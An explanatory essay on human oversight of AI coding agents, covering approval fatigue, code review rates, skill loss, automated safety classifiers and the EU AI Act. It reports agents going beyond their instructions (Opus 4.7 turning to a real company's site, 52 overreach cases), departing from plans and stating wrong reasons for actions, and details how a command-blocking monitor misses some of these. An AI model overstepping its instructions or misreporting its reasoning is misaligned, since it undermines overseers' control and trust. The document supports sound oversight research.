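Officers and their subordinates also share years of training. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents have no such common background, and that people can't rely on conversation to correct an agent's misunderstanding as they might a subordinate's. Before the agent starts, people therefore have to write down their reasons, their limits and the conditions under which it should call a human, and they have to revise these after each job. This gives more weight to the planning, programming and learning functions on Sheridan's list, and less to monitoring,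 because a person who approved every action would lose the benefit of having an agent.

Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It might be told to decline low-priority requests, but the head may care more about a nervous student's question than about an invitation from a famous institute. They perhaps understate what an agent already knows. Today's models have learned a great deal about ordinary customs from human writing, and most would guess that a shop doesn't want to give money away, but they can't guess that this particular shop's accountant needs the payment records unchanged until Friday. The person giving the order should devote the most space to facts of that kind.

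### Is a surprise a mistake?

An agent will sometimes do something its supervisor didn't expect, however good the order. Greg Search, a test pilot who was the first in the Air Force to operate one of its CCA drones, argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that the drones' operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits.

An ordinary autopilot should do only what its engineers programmed, so pilots have good reason to treat unexpected behaviour as a fault. But the software that flies a CCA has learned from training, and it is valuable partly because it can find solutions its operator hasn't thought of. If one corner of a patrol area became unavailable, a human pilot would probably fly along the new boundary, while the software might cut across to cover more ground. That could improve the patrol or leave a gap. Search thinks that operators who reject everything they don't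 understand might as well have ordinary remote-controlled drones.

His own experience shows how hard the advice is to follow. On an early test flight, the software had to keep the aircraft at a set height and speed inside an area on the map, but could choose which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search immediately ordered the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to lower the risk of a mid-air collision. He was right not to stop to consider the turn's merits. An operator can safely assess an unexpected action before intervening only if there is time and the result can be reversed. Otherwise, it is better to stop the machine first and assess the action afterwards.

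Search also recommends giving operators measured probabilities that the software will succeed at each task, because people are poor at judging which tasks will be difficult for it. For example, software trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of another shape. Programmers need the same kind of information about their agents, since one engineer's success with a translation is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a vague request for a new feature.

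A programmer usually has more time than a pilot. If an agent rewrites a part of the shop that nobody mentioned, the programmer can keep the change in a separate copy, run the tests and see whether it is an improvement. Opus 4.7's turn towards the real company was also a surprise, and a supervisor who saw the website's address could have judged it in a minute. Nobody was watching, and Anthropic learned of the incident only when it reviewed its old records in July.

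## How well do people check the work of AI agents?

Nobody was supervising the agent in the Opus 4.7 incident, so it can't show how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Measurements from ordinary programming give a better idea. People often approve a dangerous command without noticing the danger, although they readily reject an agent's plan. They also read a smaller share of the finished code as agents write more of it.

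For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, drafted plans with the agent, occasionally watched it work and reviewed what it produced. Many tools also ask the user to approve each action. The table uses the example of the agent repairing the online shop's checkout to show the four forms of oversight that take place once a task has begun.

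| Form of supervision | What the programmer sees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command at a time, such as "delete this folder" | The programmer stops reading the requests |
| Approving a plan | A page describing the intended repair | The agent departs from the plan or meets something it doesn't cover |
| Watching and interrupting | A fast stream of commands and stated reasons | The programmer looks away, or the reasons don't match the actions |
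| Reviewing the result | The changed code and the test results | There is too much code to read, and any email the agent sent has already gone |

### Approving one action at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

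A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

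Programmers call this decline "approval fatigue". But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main cause. Most testers had probably never read the requests closely, because nearly every request is harmless.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's database is at risk. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product. The true rate for careful professionals may therefore be higher. But by mid-2026, 62 per cent of real users had at some point switched the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

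### When the plan stands in for the work

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. A plan usually comes at the start of a task, is written in plain language, and settles questions programmers have opinions about, such as what the shop should do with an expired code. The rejections show that users read plans, but many are probably ordinary differences of taste, so the figure doesn't show how often people would catch a dangerous plan.

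Some developers then rely too much on the agent's plan. Several whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated it as a faithful record of what the agent went on to do. One checked only the plan and the outcome, and said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, but another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the same project.

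A pilot can compare a flight plan with the aircraft's measured position. A programmer who compares an agent's plan with the agent's own summary has no independent measurement, because a mistaken agent may write a mistaken summary. A list of the files that changed is a better check and takes seconds to read. If the plan mentions only the checkout page and the list includes the payment records, the agent has departed from its plan. The interviews can't show how often this happens, and the developers were describing the agents of mid-2025, which were weaker than today's.

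### Watching and interrupting

The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Most had broken their projects into small tasks that finished quickly, so they just glanced at the agent's stated reasons or noticed when a task was taking unusually long. One estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10 per cent of the time, and sounded confident anyway. Another found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

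Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

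Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but people who approve every action can redirect the agent at each request, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they stopped approving each action, they would interrupt more even if they paid no more attention than before. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Some users are clearly watching, but the data don't show how many harmful actions they stop.

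Watching also becomes harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where more can go wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude, which classified these actions, tends to overestimate human involvement.

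The agent can notice some problems itself and stop to ask about them. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But an agent that is wrongly confident, as Opus 4.7 was, may not ask.

### Twice the output, fewer comments

On most programming teams, a colleague reviews each proposed change (a "pull request") as a final safeguard before it joins the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a software company whose technology chief in June 2025 ordered engineers to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

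The company reached its target, with the average active developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI and other things changed at the company too, He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. Code review changed even more than code writing did.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
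|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 by the end. The number that received no written comment from a person quadrupled, from about 61 to roughly 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved twice as many as before.

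So far, the drop in human review doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for, or people may never have caught much when they approved changes without comment. But the number of changes tripled, so the number of reversals did too. Developers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Colleagues also learn how a program works by reviewing it, and the number of reversals doesn't measure how much of that learning is lost.

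Other evidence suggests that the change isn't limited to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public AI research software, people other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappeared when the calculation was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people account for much of it. Among the most automated contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they had agents, so agents explain only part of their low rate.

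Automated code review doesn't necessarily make the work easier for human reviewers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews than those who didn't. Teams with the heaviest review load may be the ones that adopt it, which could hide a benefit.

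### Do programmers learn enough to supervise?

A reviewer has to understand the code, and people have usually learned to do that by writing code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help interferes with this learning. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks using a Python library for handling several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

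The group with AI scored 17 per cent lower, a difference of two grade points that chance would produce about once in a hundred such experiments. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. The result is credible partly because it was awkward for Tamkin, who works at Anthropic, and Shen, who did the research in an Anthropic programme.

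How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Those who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. But the 26 people with AI fell into six patterns of use, so each average rests on only a few people. Participants also chose their own approach, and more capable programmers may simply have asked better questions.

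The experiment had programmers use a chat assistant, not an agent, and tested the same day how well they had learned something new. It doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, so even experienced people can fail to learn when they delegate.

Developers report gains as well as losses. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37 per cent described taking on work they couldn't have done before. Many said they had learned new skills with AI. But people are poor judges of how well they understand something they haven't had to do alone. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said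 he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice to the attention, critical judgement and knowledge needed to supervise an agent. In their view, current tools make the problem worse by requiring constant approvals and producing more text than anyone can read.

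AI agents add a danger that the automated plants Bainbridge wrote about didn't have. AI companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their models. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing that kind of work and make the next generation harder to check.

The argument combines several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

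| Claim | Evidence from people using AI to program | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades during a session | Testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later | Mackworth's clock experiment |
| People check less as they gain experience | Experienced users approve automatically twice as often, but also interrupt more | Complacency experiments in flight simulations |
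| People don't learn what they delegate | Lower quiz scores with a chat assistant | Studies of students and office workers |
| Experts lose skills they once had | Developers say they understand agents' code less well than their own | Airline pilots' navigation errors, and the disputed Polish colonoscopy study |
| Training on approvals makes agents harder to check | A possibility that Mitchell and colleagues raise | Users' preference for chatbots that flatter them |

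The claim about experts matters most to the slogan, but the evidence for it comes mainly from aviation and medicine and is mixed. The interviews add less support than they seem to, because Passi co-wrote both papers. It is reasonable to believe that supervising agents dulls people's attention for the rest of the afternoon, but not yet that it permanently damages their judgement.

Critics reply that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts. That makes mistakes more serious, but it doesn't show that people can't learn, and the rising interruption rate is weak evidence that some do. A company could settle much of the dispute by having randomly chosen developers write some code unaided every week and, after a year, comparing how many planted faults they and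 the other developers found.

### Moving the checks into software

If people approve dangerous commands without reading them, perhaps agents should not ask them to approve commands at all. Anthropic argues that a supervisor needs to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Tests, formal proofs, automated reviewers and limited permissions could do most of the routine checking. The software company StrongDM goes further and tells its agents that humans must not review code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

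Since August, Claude Code has used an automated check by default for many users. A separate AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. In the experiment with planted commands, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0 per cent). People refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding a human approver would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent.

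The check does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes work, and calls the system a poor substitute for it.

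An imperfect check can still make a person's job much easier. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. At that rate it would block about 40 harmless actions, along with 8 of the dangerous ones. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. People searching luggage missed far fewer targets when targets were common, so programmers would probably miss fewer dangerous actions too. In practice, the agent usually tries another approach after a block, and the user has to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

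In a comment on the announcement, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't work. But he points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that got through, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doubts that any check on commands can catch an agent that follows a project's instructions to install a harmful package, because the command would look like hundreds of legitimate ones. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

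### Who checks the checks?

Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One thought people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That condition is hard to meet, because an agent can make the same mistake in both the code and the test. If the shop's agent wrongly treats expired discounts as valid, it may write code that grants them and a test that passes when they are granted.

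A formal proof covers every possible input, whereas tests try only a chosen few. Someone states in mathematical language what the program must do, the agent writes the program and a proof that it does so, and a small, well-studied piece of software checks each step of the proof. A convincing but invalid proof fails this check. But if the statement is only that no customer ever pays more than the list price, a program that honours expired discounts satisfies it, and so does one that charges nothing. A person still has to decide whether the statement captures what the owner wants, although a page of such statements is much quicker to read than the code.

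Automated reviewers can miss the same mistakes as the agents they review. If two reviewers each miss 11 per cent of dangerous commands and their mistakes are unrelated, about 1.2 per cent get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 11 per cent get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. Models trained on similar text will fall in between. One of the developers interviewed trusted a result more when two different agents agreed, which is sensible only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

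Limiting an agent's permissions works even when nobody notices a mistake, but someone has to set the limits correctly, and nobody did in the security tests that reached real companies. The simplest safeguard is for a person to try the forbidden action before the agent starts and confirm that it fails.

People can also check a sample of what the software has passed. Suppose an automated reviewer passes 1,000 changes a week, and an engineer examines 60 of them closely, chosen at random, and finds no serious fault. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases examined:

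highest likely fault rate = 3 / 60 = 5 per cent

Up to 50 of that week's changes could still contain a serious fault. The engineer would have to examine 600 changes to bring the limit down to half a per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an automated reviewer has become unreliable, but permissions are a better defence against one rare disaster.

### What European law asks of an overseer

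Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and grading exams, but the article would not normally cover an agent that repairs a shop's checkout. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to disregard or reverse its output or stop the system.

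Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The original date can therefore no longer be relied on to determine when a particular system must comply.

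An approval button doesn't satisfy these requirements by itself. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat "in the loop" and "on the loop" as descriptions of a person's role in a process. They interpret the article as also requiring that this person can correct the system and is prepared and able to do so effectively. On that reading, the testers who approved dangerous commands weren't overseeing the system, even though they had the right role and the power to refuse.

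The law requires more of human oversight than researchers know how to deliver. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, but acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions that make it effective. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they had no real means of preventing, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX pilots.

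### Designs for better oversight

Mitchell and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to support overseers. A tool could have programmers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that they don't simply adopt it. It could show related actions together instead of interrupting for each one. Employers could rotate people between supervising and working unaided, limit how long they supervise at a stretch, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approval. These proposals are based on earlier research, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them on people supervising agents. Some have drawbacks. Software that measures how long each reviewer looks at a change is also workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that people dislike tools that make them think harder.

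Planting known errors looks the most promising, because airports already do it with images of fake weapons. The company that He and colleagues studied could add a harmless fault to one pull request in a hundred and remove it before release. Within a few months it would know how many of these faults people catch and how many they approve without comment, which nobody can tell from the approvals alone. Anthropic ran a one-off version of this test with planted commands.

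Overseers also need a realistic amount to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and focus on students close to a grade boundary.

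The groups then designed better screens on paper. Nobody has yet compared these designs with the original task, but a screen that picked out the ten most doubtful answers would give an overseer two minutes to check each one. Two or three of the ten should be chosen at random instead, because an AI can also be wrong about an answer that looks easy.
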